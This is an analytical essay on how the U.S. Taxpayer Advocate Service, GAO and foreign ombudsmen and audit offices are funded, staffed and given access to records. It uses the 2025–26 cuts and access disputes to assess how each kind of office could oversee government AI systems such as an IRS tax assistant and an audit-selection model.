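Every annual appropriations act since fiscal 2006 has set a minimum budget for the Taxpayer Advocate Service (TAS). According to TAS's *Objectives Report to Congress*, this lets the office decide how to use its resources without review by the IRS or the rest of the executive branch. If the IRS runs short of money for its phone lines, for example, it cannot cover the shortfall by cutting TAS's budget below the minimum.

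In 2025 TAS nevertheless lost a quarter of its staff. *After 'Smooth' 2025 Tax Season, Taxpayer Advocate Anticipates Challenges This Year* (Bramwell, 2026) reproduces the IRS's count, in which TAS fell from 1,971 employees on 25 January to 1,475 on 18 December. The whole IRS fell from 102,101 to 74,465, or by 27%. The difference between the two rates is too small to attribute to the minimum. The Chief Counsel's office and the division that answers taxpayers' calls had no such protection, yet they lost smaller shares of their staff than TAS did, 18% and 21% respectively.

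Most of the people who left the Taxpayer Advocate Service (TAS) accepted an offer to go. Its *National Taxpayer Advocate's Introductory Remarks* (2025) reports that by 4 June, 84 employees had taken the first deferred resignation offer, 338 had signed agreements under a second one from the Treasury, and 33 had taken early retirement or a buyout. These 455 people were 93% of the 490 that TAS then expected to lose, and the office ended the year five below that projection. Deferred resignation lets employees stop working while the government keeps paying them for some months, so part of TAS's protected budget probably paid people who no longer handled cases.

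The Taxpayer Advocate Service (TAS) could not hire to replace departing staff. It had expected to bring in about 100 case advocates, who work on individual taxpayers' problems, by the end of March 2025, but a government-wide hiring freeze on 20 January stopped that. TAS's *Continue recruitment efforts to increase staffing levels focusing on targeted areas* (2025) lists all hiring as paused while the office waits for guidance from the Treasury and the IRS's human resources office.

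The minimum worked as intended by keeping the IRS from taking TAS's money, but it did not protect TAS's staffing in 2025. The hiring freeze and resignation offers came from above the IRS and reduced staff without cutting TAS's budget. An exemption from hiring freezes would have helped more, and a minimum number of posts might have too. The tax code requires at least one local advocate in each state, but TAS could lose most of its remaining staff without breaking that rule.

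The minimum could still matter in a year when Congress cuts the IRS. The administration's fiscal 2026 budget proposed cutting the agency's regular appropriation by 20%. Without a minimum, TAS would have had to compete with the people who answer phones and process returns for what was left.

Staff cuts at a host agency also hurt an embedded advocate by sending it more work. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (TAS) takes people whom the IRS's ordinary channels have failed, and those channels got worse for anyone who needed to talk to a person. According to TAS figures for the 2026 filing season, IRS employees answered only 31% of calls to the line for people who could not pay their tax in full, after an average wait of 45 minutes. They answered 19% of calls to the line for people whose returns the IRS had stopped on suspicion of identity theft. An external ombudsman would also receive more complaints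 in such a year, but the same freeze would not necessarily have reduced its staff.

### Automated collection during a shutdown

A guaranteed minimum share of an appropriation does not protect an office when the appropriation lapses. The federal government's funding lapsed on 1 October 2025. Accounting Today's *IRS closes 'most operations' as shutdown continues* (2025) reported that leftover money from an earlier law kept the IRS running for the first five days. On 8 October the agency began sending staff home. Taxpayer Advocate Service (TAS) offices across the country closed, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Staff Furloughed as Senate Advances Its Leadership* (2025). Accounting Today's *Tax strategy the impact of cuts and the shutdown on the IRS* reported that TAS kept only 93 employees. That was about 6% of its staff, and the IRS cancelled taxpayers' appointments with the service.

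The shutdown lasted 43 days. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2025) had reopened all its offices by 19 November, but was warning callers of slow replies while it sorted through the cases, calls and faxes that had arrived in the meantime. It was taking financial hardship cases and the most critical emergencies first.

The IRS's computers keep running during a government shutdown. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Authorize the Office of the Taxpayer Advocate to Assist Certain Taxpayers* (2024) reports that the IRS sent out thousands of levies, which are orders to seize wages, bank balances or government benefits, during the shutdowns of 2013 and 2018–19. Staff had programmed the levies before the money ran out, and sending them required no new spending. Banks also have up to 21 days to hand over money after a levy, so a levy issued in mid-September can empty an account during an October shutdown.

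The tax code requires the IRS to release a levy that causes economic hardship, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service (TAS) normally helps determine whether a levy does so. But the Antideficiency Act forbids agencies to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, or to accept volunteer work, except in emergencies that involve human life or "the protection of property". The IRS, with the agreement of the Treasury and OMB, takes "property" to mean government property, so protecting a taxpayer's bank balance does not qualify for the exception.

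The Taxpayer Advocate Service (TAS) has two replies to the IRS's view that "property" means government property. The first is that the statute uses the word without qualification, and Congress could easily have added "government" if it had meant that. The second is that even on the IRS's reading, somebody has to decide whether the seized money is properly the government's, because the IRS has no right to keep it if the levy causes hardship. The second reply seems better, since it accepts the IRS's definition and still requires someone to be at work to apply it. TAS does not expect the executive branch to change its position. It has asked Congress to let the Advocate commit money during a funding lapse to help people in economic hardship, and to let the IRS do the same to obey a Taxpayer Assistance Order. TAS repeated the request in its 2026 recommendations.

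Oversight of AI systems would have the same gap. In 2025 the IRS kept its website and some automated phone services available while TAS was shut. An AI tax assistant could have kept giving a wrong answer about a deduction for five weeks, with hardly anyone at TAS to take complaints. TAS's proposal would only partly fix this, because it covers help for people in hardship but not research into the system that caused it.

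### The Homeland Security closures

TAS shrank along with the rest of the IRS, whereas the Department of Homeland Security singled out its oversight offices. On 21 March 2025 it moved to close three of them: the civil rights office that Schlanger once ran and the ombudsmen for immigration detention and for people who have trouble with immigration applications. It put nearly all their staff on leave and started to lay them off. A spokesperson said that the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement and called them "internal adversaries".

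Six days earlier, the President had signed a law that funded the government for the rest of the fiscal year, so money was not the obstacle. Congress had also created all three offices by statute.

In April 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights and two other advocacy groups sued in the federal district court in Washington, arguing that a department cannot abolish an office that Congress has established. The department replied that it had not abolished any of the offices, and that it would keep performing the functions the law required and rebuild the offices with smaller staffs. The three offices therefore still existed in law and people could still send them complaints, but most of their investigators had gone.

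That defence is hard to rebut in court, because a statute that creates an office rarely says how many people should work there. A judge can order a department to have a civil rights officer, but would find it much harder to decide whether the officer needs ten investigators or a hundred. An agency can therefore get most of the benefit of closing an embedded office without any change to the law that created it.

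The Taxpayer Advocate Service (TAS) is somewhat better placed to survive. Congress specifies its funding every year, so the IRS would have to account for the money if it emptied the office. TAS also has supporters in both parties on the tax-writing committees. But its losses in 2025 show how much an office can shrink without anyone having to defend a decision to shrink it.

### GAO and the votes of Congress

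The executive could not have done this to GAO, but Congress can. GAO received $811.9 million in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed $415.4 million for fiscal 2026, a cut of 49%. GAO was then challenging the administration for withholding money that Congress had appropriated, and the President's party held the committee's majority.

The cut did not happen. The Senate's committee proposed keeping GAO's budget flat, and the law that ended the shutdown in November 2025 funded the legislative branch for the year, including $811.9 million for GAO. An appropriations bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the majority needed some votes from the other party, which had a strong reason to protect an auditor that was investigating the President's spending. GAO has now received the same sum for three years in a row, which buys less each year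 as salaries rise.

An office that belongs to the legislature has no other source of support if the legislature turns against it. In the mid-1990s Congress cut GAO's budget by about a quarter over two years. In 1995 Congress also stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on technical subjects for more than two decades. That office closed, although the law that created it stayed in force, much as the Homeland Security statutes did in 2025.

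Being in the legislative branch does not protect GAO from shutdowns either. It is funded through that branch's appropriation, so if Congress does not pass the appropriation on time, GAO runs out of money as an executive agency would.

### How often audit offices control their own money

GAO and the National Audit Office are unusual in keeping the executive at such a distance from their budgets. OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) is a joint study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the INTOSAI Development Initiative, which supports national audit offices. It draws on a 2023 survey of 166 such offices:

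| Audit offices that... | Share |
|---|---|
| must submit their budget through the finance ministry | 74% |
| submit it directly to the legislature | 20% |
| report interference in the budget process, including cuts and late payment | 44% |
| have full control over spending once they have the money | 41% |

A typical national audit office's budget request therefore goes through the finance ministry, which the office audits, before reaching the legislature. Its funding arrangement is closer to that of the UK's Parliamentary Ombudsman than to GAO's.

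These answers come from the offices themselves, and an auditor that gets less money than it asked for may be quick to call that interference. Finance ministries also have a legitimate interest in total government spending. But the offices' scores for financial and administrative autonomy fell by four points on a 100-point index between 2020 and 2023, and it seems unlikely that they all became quicker to allege interference at the same time.

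The Mexico Declaration, which audit offices adopted in 2007, is the main international standard. It calls for these offices to have financial and managerial autonomy and adequate staff and money. Many countries have similar provisions in law, but getting governments to observe them is difficult. Only 43% of the offices can appeal to a supreme court or its equivalent when someone interferes.

OECD/IDI suggest several more practical protections. A parliament can have its own independent budget office assess what the auditors need, so that members do not have to rely on the finance ministry's figures. A government that cuts an audit office's budget to meet its fiscal rules can explain the decision publicly. Indonesia's audit office and its House of Representatives follow an agreed procedure for preparing, reviewing and approving the office's budget, which makes a sudden cut easier to notice.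 OECD/IDI also warn against giving an audit office new duties without the resources to carry them out. This warning applies well to AI, because a parliament can easily ask its auditors to examine every department's algorithms without funding the data scientists needed for the work.

For auditors, as for TAS, control over money does not guarantee control over hiring. The study cites a 2021 World Bank index in which only 22 of 118 countries fully met the criteria for staffing autonomy. Where auditors belong to the general civil service, the executive often sets the rules on whom the office may recruit and what it may pay them. South Africa's Auditor-General, by contrast, sets its own job requirements and makes its own hiring decisions, so it could not lose a hundred recruits to a hiring freeze imposed from outside.

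The study also argues that a good reputation protects an auditor's budget, because cutting a trusted auditor does a politician more political harm. Its evidence is mostly interviews and a questionnaire that 50 audit offices answered, so it shows what auditors believe more than what works. GAO's avoidance of a budget cut in 2025 fits the argument, but the Senate's voting rules explain it at least as well.

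### Which exposure each placement removes

An embedded advocate can lose money or staff through the decisions of its host agency's managers, through a president or department that controls hiring, or through a lapse in funding. A minimum budget like the Taxpayer Advocate Service's is worth having because it removes most of the danger from the agency's managers. It gives little protection against hiring controls and none when funding lapses.

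An external ombudsman doesn't depend on a host agency. Whether it is also independent of the wider executive depends on how it is funded, which its title doesn't reliably indicate. Sweden's ombudsmen submit their budget proposal to the Riksdag, whereas Britain's must first agree its budget with the Treasury, a department within its remit. The Treasury can therefore influence how many complaints the ombudsman can afford to investigate.

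A legislative audit office on the American or British model depends on the legislature alone. The other offices depend on it too, because legislatures vote the money for all of them, but placement affects how openly a cut has to happen. The House committee that tried to halve GAO's budget had to publish a figure and win over the Senate, and it failed. TAS lost a quarter of its people without any vote in Congress, and Homeland Security emptied three offices in the same week that their funding became law.

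## Access to AI systems and the knowledge to judge them

An oversight office that keeps its budget and staff can still fail to check an AI system if the agency withholds the records or nobody in the office can understand them. Placement affects both access and expertise. An embedded advocate works in its host agency's computer systems every day, whereas an outside auditor has to request almost everything. But the auditor usually has a stronger legal right to what it requests and is more likely to employ people who can test a model.

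### The records an AI check needs

Suppose a taxpayer complains in September that the tax office's assistant gave a wrong answer in March. An investigator who types in the same question may get a correct answer if the office has since changed the model, its instructions or the guidance it draws on. To find out what happened, the investigator needs the March conversation and a record of the version that produced it. For the audit-selection model, the investigator needs the scores of thousands of returns, including those the model did not select, and the results of the audits.

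The table lists the main records. Its last column shows what the agency's AI governance policy, IRS (2026), requires of its own staff.

| Record | What an overseer can check with it | What the IRS requires |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Whether the system exists, what it is for and who approved it | An entry for nearly every AI use, from early development to retirement |
| Contract and vendor documents | What the supplier promised and what it must disclose | Documents that explain what the model does and let staff track its performance |
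| Test results | Whether the system worked before launch, and for whom | Testing before deployment and an impact assessment, for high-impact AI |
| Data | Whether the model learned from sound examples | An entry for each dataset once the system is in use |
| Version history | Which model produced a given answer or score | An updated entry after retraining or another significant change |
| Individual outputs | What the system told one person, or how it scored them | Ongoing monitoring, for high-impact AI |
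| Staff instructions | Whether employees can overrule the system | Training and human oversight, for high-impact AI |

AI is *high-impact* when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect, for example on someone's rights or access to services. The IRS presumes that any AI that influences whether it audits a taxpayer is high-impact, but its list of presumed high-impact uses does not mention assistants that answer general tax questions. An overseer might therefore find a full set of tests for the audit model but only an inventory entry for the assistant.

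Officials can decide that a presumed high-impact system is not high-impact, and the Treasury's chief AI officer can waive some of the safeguards. Both decisions require a written justification. An overseer would benefit from asking for these justifications early, since they show where the agency chose to do less checking.

The inventory omits AI that a contractor uses at its own option. It also depends on staff to enter their systems, and some IRS tools have been missing from it. Employees need permission to view an entry, and if staff update an entry without keeping the old one, the inventory cannot show which version was running at an earlier date. Units with systems too sensitive for the inventory keep separate databases, which they must open for oversight when the chief data and analytics officer tells them to. That officer's duties also include promoting the use of AI across the IRS,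 which fits poorly with controlling access for oversight.

### What each office can demand

| Office | Legal power | Speed | If the agency refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer Advocate Service | Access to tax information its duties require; no express right to other records | Immediate in systems its staff already use, otherwise up to the IRS | It can complain to the Commissioner and report to Congress |
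| TIGTA | A right to timely access to all the agency's records, and subpoenas for records outside government | Usually quick, since it works within the Treasury | It reports the refusal to the Treasury Secretary and can tell Congress |
| UK Parliamentary Ombudsman | The High Court's powers to require documents and witnesses | The Ombudsman sets the deadline | It can refer obstruction to the court, which can punish it as contempt |
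| Sweden's Parliamentary Ombudsmen | A constitutional right to information and documents from public authorities | The ombudsman sets the deadline | A public prosecutor must help on request |
| GAO | A statutory right to agency records | At least 20 days after a formal demand, and often much longer | It can report the refusal to the President and Congress, then sue |

The ombudsmen have strong formal powers. The Parliamentary Commissioner Act 1967 allows the British ombudsman to demand relevant documents from the department and from anyone else who may hold them, which would include a software vendor. Officials cannot refuse by citing their ordinary duty of secrecy, although Cabinet papers are exempt. Sweden's ombudsmen supervise public authorities, so they would reach most vendors only through the authority that signed the contract.

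Investigators can compel only the documents they know to ask for. An ombudsman who demands "the file" on an audited family may receive the letters and the account history, but not the score that led to the audit. The agency would have complied with the demand, and the ombudsman might never learn that a model was involved.

### Why the Taxpayer Advocate has to ask

Members of Congress wanted the Advocate inside the IRS partly so that it would have better access. Nina Olson's history of the office describes them as trying to balance immediate access to information and planning against constant pressure to adopt the leadership's point of view. The Advocate has largely gained that access. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2026 Purple Book* (2025), a collection of proposals to Congress, describes the office's access to IRS systems and data as significant.

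The same book asks Congress to guarantee that access, because the IRS has sometimes refused the Advocate's office, or failed to give it in full and on time:

- audit files of taxpayers whom the office was helping;
- a place at meetings between those taxpayers and the IRS, even when the taxpayer asked for it;
- advice that the IRS's lawyers had given to other parts of the agency;
- information for the Advocate's reports to Congress on problems that affect many taxpayers.

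The audit file may show what the examiner did with the model's score, and the examiner would have to explain it at the meeting. The legal advice may settle whether the family has any right to an explanation. Without the wider data, the Advocate cannot tell whether the model picks low-income families too often.

The *Purple Book* does not count the refusals, and its examples come from the Advocate's reports for 2016 and 2018. The gap in the law is easier to establish. Tax secrecy rules let Treasury employees see the tax information their duties require. But the National Taxpayer Advocate's *Clarify the Taxpayer Advocate Service’s Access to Files, Meetings, and Other Information* explained a year earlier that no law expressly entitles the Advocate to attend meetings or to obtain other IRS information. A model's test results and a vendor's manual are mostly "other information", because they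 describe a system and not a taxpayer. The Advocate therefore has a stronger legal claim to information about individual cases than to the records needed to study the model.

A 2019 law requires the Treasury to give the Advocate statistical support for the annual report. The support covers studies and the review of information the office already has, so it would help the Advocate analyse the model's scores but not obtain them.

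Section 403 of the Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act, the Senate bill that would also let the Advocate hire lawyers, would close much of the gap. It would require the IRS to give the Advocate timely access to information, legal advice and taxpayer conferences, according to *Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act Advances Long Overdue Reforms* (Jennings and Sepp, 2026), a summary for the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group. The Advocate's own proposal does not include a right to sue, but it would still help, because an IRS manager can put off a colleague's request more easily than a legal duty.

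### GAO's rights and the refusals of 2025 and 2026

GAO has the most elaborate procedure for dealing with an agency's refusal to hand over records. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the Comptroller General first sends the agency head a written demand, and the head has 20 days to justify withholding the records. GAO can then report the refusal to the President, OMB and Congress, and finally file a civil suit.

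Under the statute, the President or the director of OMB can block the suit by certifying both that the record is internal deliberation or law-enforcement material of a kind exempt from freedom-of-information requests and that its release would substantially impair the government's work. A model that selects people to investigate could plausibly count as law-enforcement material.

GAO may also be unable to get records through the courts. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for the records of an energy task force, and a district judge dismissed the case because GAO's head, the Comptroller General, had suffered no personal injury. GAO did not appeal. In 2017 Congress expressly authorised such suits, but the injury requirement comes from the Constitution, so another judge could still dismiss one for the same reason.

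For most of its history GAO has relied on cooperation and negotiation instead, but its *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal 2025 describes repeated difficulty obtaining types of information it had received in the past. In audits of how agencies protect sensitive data, GAO asked for existing security policies and for descriptions of the people who had access to certain computer systems. The Small Business Administration sent nothing, and the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Education each sent a little. Veterans Affairs gave no substantive explanation, while Education argued that pending lawsuits prevented it from sending more.

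This work concerned the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created on 20 January 2025. His order told agency heads to give DOGE full and prompt access to all unclassified records and systems, according to GAO's *DOGE* (2026). GAO's own access was much slower. Bracken (2026) reported in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* that the audit took 18 months, that four of the six agencies gave incomplete information, and that the other two did not engage. Two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate at all, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*. GAO could not establish how far DOGE's access had extended or whether DOGE staff had followed security rules.

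GAO had similar trouble auditing DOGE's personnel. It asked the White House and 25 agencies about staff training and financial disclosures. *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE*, a report by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, found that nine agencies gave detailed answers and ten gave none. The White House answered some questions but supplied no documents. The Office of Personnel Management had closed ten offices and lost a third of its staff. In July 2026 it likewise gave GAO none of the documents requested about these changes, and GAO's review ran to two pages.

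Some agencies have rejected requests because they came from a committee's senior minority member, currently a Democrat. GAO treats such requests like a chair's, but this protects the opposition's audits only if agencies accept the practice. In May, Government Executive (2025) reported that OMB had told GAO it would cooperate only when doing so did not impede the President's agenda. OMB's refusals could also hamper an audit of the AI rules it sets for the whole government.

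None of these disputes was mainly about an AI model, but the records at issue were simpler than a model's test data. An agency that will not name the people who can log in to a system is unlikely to hand over the system's training data. GAO also has fewer ways around a refusal when it audits a model. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would not cooperate with one study, GAO's analysts pieced together what they could from court filings, official notices and press releases, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026). An audit of a model that scores tax returns could not rely on such sources, because nobody publishes the scores of individual returns.

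GAO still gets what it needs for most of its work, its general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told NOTUS, though it does not track how many audits run into problems. GAO's leaders singled out some agencies as particularly uncooperative, but not the IRS or the Treasury. Agencies also resisted before 2025. GAO complained in 2024 that President Biden's Education Department had regularly delayed giving it information, and GAO had to ask members of Congress to intervene.

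That kind of pressure probably matters more than the right to sue. An agency has little to fear from a report to Congress if the majority agrees with its refusal. GAO's access therefore depends on Congress much as the Advocate's depends on the IRS.

When agencies publish information, overseers sometimes don't need to request it. In March 2025 OMB took down a legally required website that showed how it releases money to agencies. GAO objected, but a lawsuit by the watchdog group CREW led a court to order the site restored. GAO then used the data in its work. A law that requires agencies to publish their AI inventories gives outside groups similar grounds to sue, but only over information the law requires to be public.

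### Tax secrecy and vendors' secrets

Tax returns are confidential by law, and each office needs a legal exception to see them. The Advocate and TIGTA qualify because they are part of the Treasury. GAO may inspect returns when it audits the IRS, but it must first notify Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, which can block the audit by a two-thirds vote within 30 days. GAO must protect the information it receives as strictly as the IRS must.

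The United States has no external ombudsman for federal taxes. If Congress created one without an exception to tax secrecy rules, the ombudsman could see taxpayers' files only with their consent. That would be enough to investigate one person's complaint about the assistant, but not to find a pattern in the audit model, because that requires the returns of people who never complained.

The tax code gives audit selection further protection by providing that no law requires disclosure of the standards for choosing returns to audit, or the data behind them, if the Treasury determines that disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. The rule has a sensible purpose, because people who knew the model's thresholds could stay just below them. It clearly limits what the public can learn, but it is less clear whether the IRS could also use it to withhold the information from an overseer that keeps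 it secret. Congress could settle the point in the provision on the Advocate's access.

Trade-secret law mainly restricts what an overseer can publish, and an office with statutory access can usually read what the agency holds. But because vendors keep some material confidential, the agency may not hold the training data or the vendor's tests. The IRS policy therefore tells staff to write documentation requirements into contracts and to require notice before a vendor adds new AI features to a product. An overseer has the best chance of getting these records if it asks for such terms before the agency signs. The Advocate is well placed to hear of a purchase that early, whereas GAO usually gets involved after the system is running.

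### Knowing the process and knowing how to test

Even an overseer who has all the records needs to know how the agency's process works and how to test a model. Few people have both kinds of knowledge.

Process knowledge covers who sees a return's score after the model produces it, which letter the IRS sends, and what it does when nobody replies. The Advocate's staff learn this from thousands of cases.

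Testing knowledge means knowing how to check whether a model does what its owner believes it does. For the assistant, a tester would write questions with known answers, ask each in several wordings, and repeat them, because the same question can get different replies. For the audit model, the tester would also need audits of randomly chosen returns to tell how many faulty returns the model missed.

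GAO has set out what such a review should cover. Its *Artificial Intelligence: An Accountability Framework for Federal Agencies and Other Entities* (2021) groups good practices under governance, data, performance and monitoring, with questions for agencies and procedures for auditors. Applied to the audit model, the questions would run roughly like this:

- **Governance:** who answers for the model, and is its goal to find errors or to raise money?
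- **Data:** where did the returns it learned from come from, and do they resemble the returns it now scores?
- **Performance:** how accurate is it, and for which groups of taxpayers?
- **Monitoring:** does anyone check whether it gets worse as tax law changes, and who can switch it off?

A general auditor can answer many of these questions by interviewing staff and reading documents, so the framework works well for identifying agencies that never tested for bias. But the auditor would have to repeat the test or design a better one to find out that an agency tested badly.

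In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing*, Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz (2025) examined how ready national audit offices are to audit AI models and found large differences between them. Drawing on a 2020 guide by five European audit offices, they write that auditors need to understand how the models work, be familiar with common programming languages, have enough computing power, and know the basics of cloud services. In a survey by the European Court of Auditors, most of the European Union's audit offices named insufficient technical skills as a challenge.

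The study relies on published documents and is not meant to be conclusive, but the audits it reviews are consistent with the survey's findings. The British and European auditors had looked mainly at strategies and governance. The Netherlands Court of Audit had also examined particular algorithms, which was unusual. GAO is probably among the better-equipped audit offices, since it has had a science and technology team and an innovation laboratory since 2019.

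Agencies are also short of AI specialists. Genaro-Moya and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 1% of AI-focused graduates in the United States chose government jobs, and that the IRS relied on temporary outside staff to evaluate audit data. An embedded advocate who lacks a data scientist cannot count on borrowing one from the host agency, and borrowing from the team that built the model may be unwise.

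Ombudsmen are probably less able than auditors to test AI systems, and they probably know less than an embedded advocate about any one agency's process. They know what a fair decision requires, such as reasons and a chance to reply, and can apply that standard to many agencies. This knowledge is often enough to judge how a department treated one person, but not whether a model is accurate.

### Whether familiarity helps

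People who favour embedded offices argue that insiders understand the agency better. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the tax office judges its audit model by how often an audit leads to a change in the tax due:

| | Low-income families | Other taxpayers |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Changed the tax due | 700 (70%) | 600 (60%) |
| Of these, changed by default because nobody replied | 400 | 50 |
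| Changed among those who replied | 300 of 600 (50%) | 550 of 950 (58%) |

A tester who sees only the first two rows would conclude that the model is right to pick more low-income families. An experienced caseworker knows that many people never receive the letter or do not understand it, and that the office then changes their tax by default. Among the taxpayers who replied, the low-income families had fewer errors. This comparison shows that the office's measure of success mixes errors with unanswered letters. A model trained on that measure will learn to pick people who do not answer. The comparison does not prove that the model is wrong, because some of the people who did not reply may have had errors to hide.

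The same caseworker may no longer find the defaults strange. After years of cases in which silence counts as an error, the caseworker may assume that this is how audits work and never think to mention it to the tester. An outsider who does not know that this is normal is better placed to ask why 400 people did not reply.

In its work on the federal student aid form, GAO found that the government's website told people to dial 7 for translation services, but that option did not exist. Anyone who followed the instruction would have found the fault, even without knowing anything about the Education Department. Insiders rarely use their own agency's services the way the public does.

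Familiarity therefore seems most useful for deciding what to examine and interpreting the data. It is less reliable for deciding whether a practice is acceptable. An embedded office can offset this by hiring outsiders, and an auditor can gain some of the insider's knowledge by talking to caseworkers before designing the test.

### Oversight offices that use AI themselves

Audit offices used AI before they began to audit it. Brazil's audit office has used a tool called Alice since 2017 to search public tenders for irregularities, and the Philippine audit office has a system that looks for unusual transactions among millions of records. These tools help auditors examine spending, but using them does not teach auditors how to examine another agency's model.

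General-purpose AI can make up for some missing technical skills, but it does not give overseers access to an agency's records. An auditor who cannot program can now use a model to write the code that compares error rates between groups. An ombudsman's office can use one to review thousands of the assistant's conversations and mark doubtful answers, or to produce fifty wordings of the same tax question. An office without a data scientist can therefore run a basic test once it has the records it needs.

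Using AI may also teach auditors how it fails. Jorg Petrovič, who is responsible for AI strategy at the European Court of Auditors, argues in its magazine, ECA Journal (2026), that the court's staff need to use AI themselves to examine how others use it. The argument is convincing for AI assistants, since anyone who has noticed a chatbot confidently stating something false will know what to look for. It is weaker for a model that scores tax returns, because a user cannot see the model's errors in a single output.

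The main drawback, as the magazine's editor, Gaston Moonen, points out, is that AI produces a great deal of material, some of it wrong, and checking it all is a daunting task. An overseer that accused an agency based on an invented finding would damage its own reputation, so someone has to verify each important result. The overseer's work shifts from writing the test to checking it, and the checker needs to understand both the statistics and the agency.

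Confidentiality also restricts which tools an office can use. GAO cannot put tax data into just any public chatbot, because it has a duty to protect agencies' information. The Advocate's staff are more restricted, because IRS policy allows IRS employees to use only generative AI that the Treasury or the IRS has approved. The host agency therefore helps choose the tools the embedded advocate may use to examine the agency's own AI. The rules also forbid trying to reverse-engineer approved AI systems unless the Treasury's mission requires it. A cautious manager could read that as a reason to stop an advocate from probing the assistant for weaknesses, so the Advocate would be wise to get written permission first.

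GAO now uses AI to support its audits, analysis and staff development, but it is hiring far fewer people who could learn to check the results. It hired 201 entry-level employees in fiscal 2023, 88 in 2024 and fewer than 10 in 2025, and it expected to lose more than 5% of its staff in 2026, many of them senior leaders. AI can do some of the missing staff's work. But auditors learn to recognise bad results by working under people who already can, and GAO will soon have fewer junior auditors and fewer experienced staff to train them.

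## How each office learns that an AI system is going wrong

Even an overseer with full access to an agency's records needs a reason to examine one system rather than another. Embedded advocates and ombudsmen usually get that reason from complaints. Auditors usually get it from a request or their own work programme, then check a sample of decisions for errors. Complaints and audits each miss errors that the other would find.

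### From a wrong answer to a complaint

Suppose the tax office's AI assistant wrongly tells a self-employed courier in March that an expense is deductible. The courier claims it, and in November receives a bill and a penalty. To complain about the assistant, the courier has to realise that its answer was wrong, rather than blame their own form-filling, and remember that the answer came from the tax office's website rather than a friend or a search engine. They then have to find an office that takes such complaints and show that the case meets its rules. Some people may also hesitate to approach an office that belongs to the tax agency.

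A courier whom the audit-selection model picked unfairly would probably not notice the unfairness, because the audit letter does not show the score. People whose faulty returns the model overlooked have no reason to complain.

Complaint surveys cover only the later steps, because they ask people who already know that they are unhappy. Most of those people do not complain. In April 2016 a survey for the UK's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) found that 36% of people unhappy with a public service complained. *Complaints Research* (Gosschalk, Prescott-Smith and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 7,540 UK adults for the same office and found that, among those unhappy with a service, 34% of white people and 40% of people from ethnic minorities had complained.

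Healthwatch's *A pain to complain* (2025) reports a much lower figure for England's NHS, where 9% of people who had experienced poor care made a formal complaint and 56% took no action. The figure is probably lower because Healthwatch counted formal complaints separately. It may be the better guide to what reaches an ombudsman, since people usually have to complain to the agency first.

Some groups are less likely to complain than others. Gosschalk and colleagues found that 73% of unhappy people aged 18 to 29 had not complained, against 56% of those in their sixties. Among people who kept quiet, 38% of those with household incomes under £20,000 feared that complaining would harm the service they received later, twice the share among those with £60,000 or more. An AI model that wrongs poor families may therefore produce fewer complaints than one that wrongs rich families. However, people with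 a disability or long-term illness complained more often than others, so not every disadvantaged group stays quiet. Only 15% of adults had heard of the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO).

None of these surveys asked about automated decisions. The complaint rate among people harmed by AI errors is presumably lower than any of these figures, because many never notice the error, but nobody seems to have measured that rate.

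### Getting a case accepted

If the courier does find the Taxpayer Advocate Service (TAS), the case must meet one of nine criteria in the IRS staff manual section *Taxpayer Advocate Service (TAS) Case Criteria* (2026). The examples in the last column are invented.

| Category | Criteria | An AI error that might qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Economic burden | 1. The taxpayer is suffering or about to suffer economic harm. 2. They face an immediate threat of adverse action. 3. They will incur significant costs without relief. 4. They will suffer irreparable injury or long-term harm without relief. | A model stops a refund that the taxpayer needs for overdue rent |
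| Systemic burden | 5. The IRS has taken over 30 days longer than normal to resolve an account problem. 6. It has missed a promised date. 7. A system or procedure has not worked as intended, or has not resolved the problem. | The assistant gives a wrong answer and the IRS will not cancel the penalty |
| Best interest of the taxpayer | 8. The way the IRS applies the law raises questions of fairness or impairs the taxpayer's rights. | The IRS cannot explain why it keeps auditing the same family |
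| Public policy | 9. The National Taxpayer Advocate decides that compelling public policy justifies helping a person or group. | One faulty version of the assistant misleads thousands of people |

The criteria are fairly generous, and taxpayers do not have to prove hardship. With some exceptions, TAS also accepts people who meet no other criterion but ask for it specifically, because it treats their reluctance to deal with the rest of the IRS as a sign that the system has failed. The courier would probably qualify under criterion 7, but IRS policy puts cases in the economic group first, so TAS would work on the courier's case later.

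The exceptions are more of a problem for overseeing automation. The IRS uses filters that hold a refund while it verifies the wages on the return. Between 1 January and 31 October, TAS will not accept cases about these holds on returns for the current tax year, although from 15 March it accepts those referred by a congressional office. In fiscal 2021, before these limits, wage-verification holds and other inquiries about refunds not yet issued made up 14% of the 264,343 cases TAS received, according to the Congressional Research Service.

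TAS also generally refuses cases under criteria 5 to 7 that concern identity theft or slow processing of returns, unless Congress refers them or they affect another dispute, such as an open audit. According to the manual, these delays usually come from overloaded offices or "systemic processing glitches". TAS has a practical reason to refuse, since it could have taken on only a fraction of the roughly 1.1 million people who, it reported, waited longer than normal for their refunds in the 2026 filing season. But an overseer badly needs to know about a glitch that delays thousands of refunds. TAS partly makes up for refusing these cases by logging the inquiries in its case database, where its staff can still look for patterns.

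Some cases never reach TAS because IRS employees keep any problem they can resolve within 24 hours, unless the taxpayer asks for a referral. This is good for the taxpayer, but if phone staff quickly cancel one penalty after another, the Advocate may not learn that the assistant is causing the penalties.

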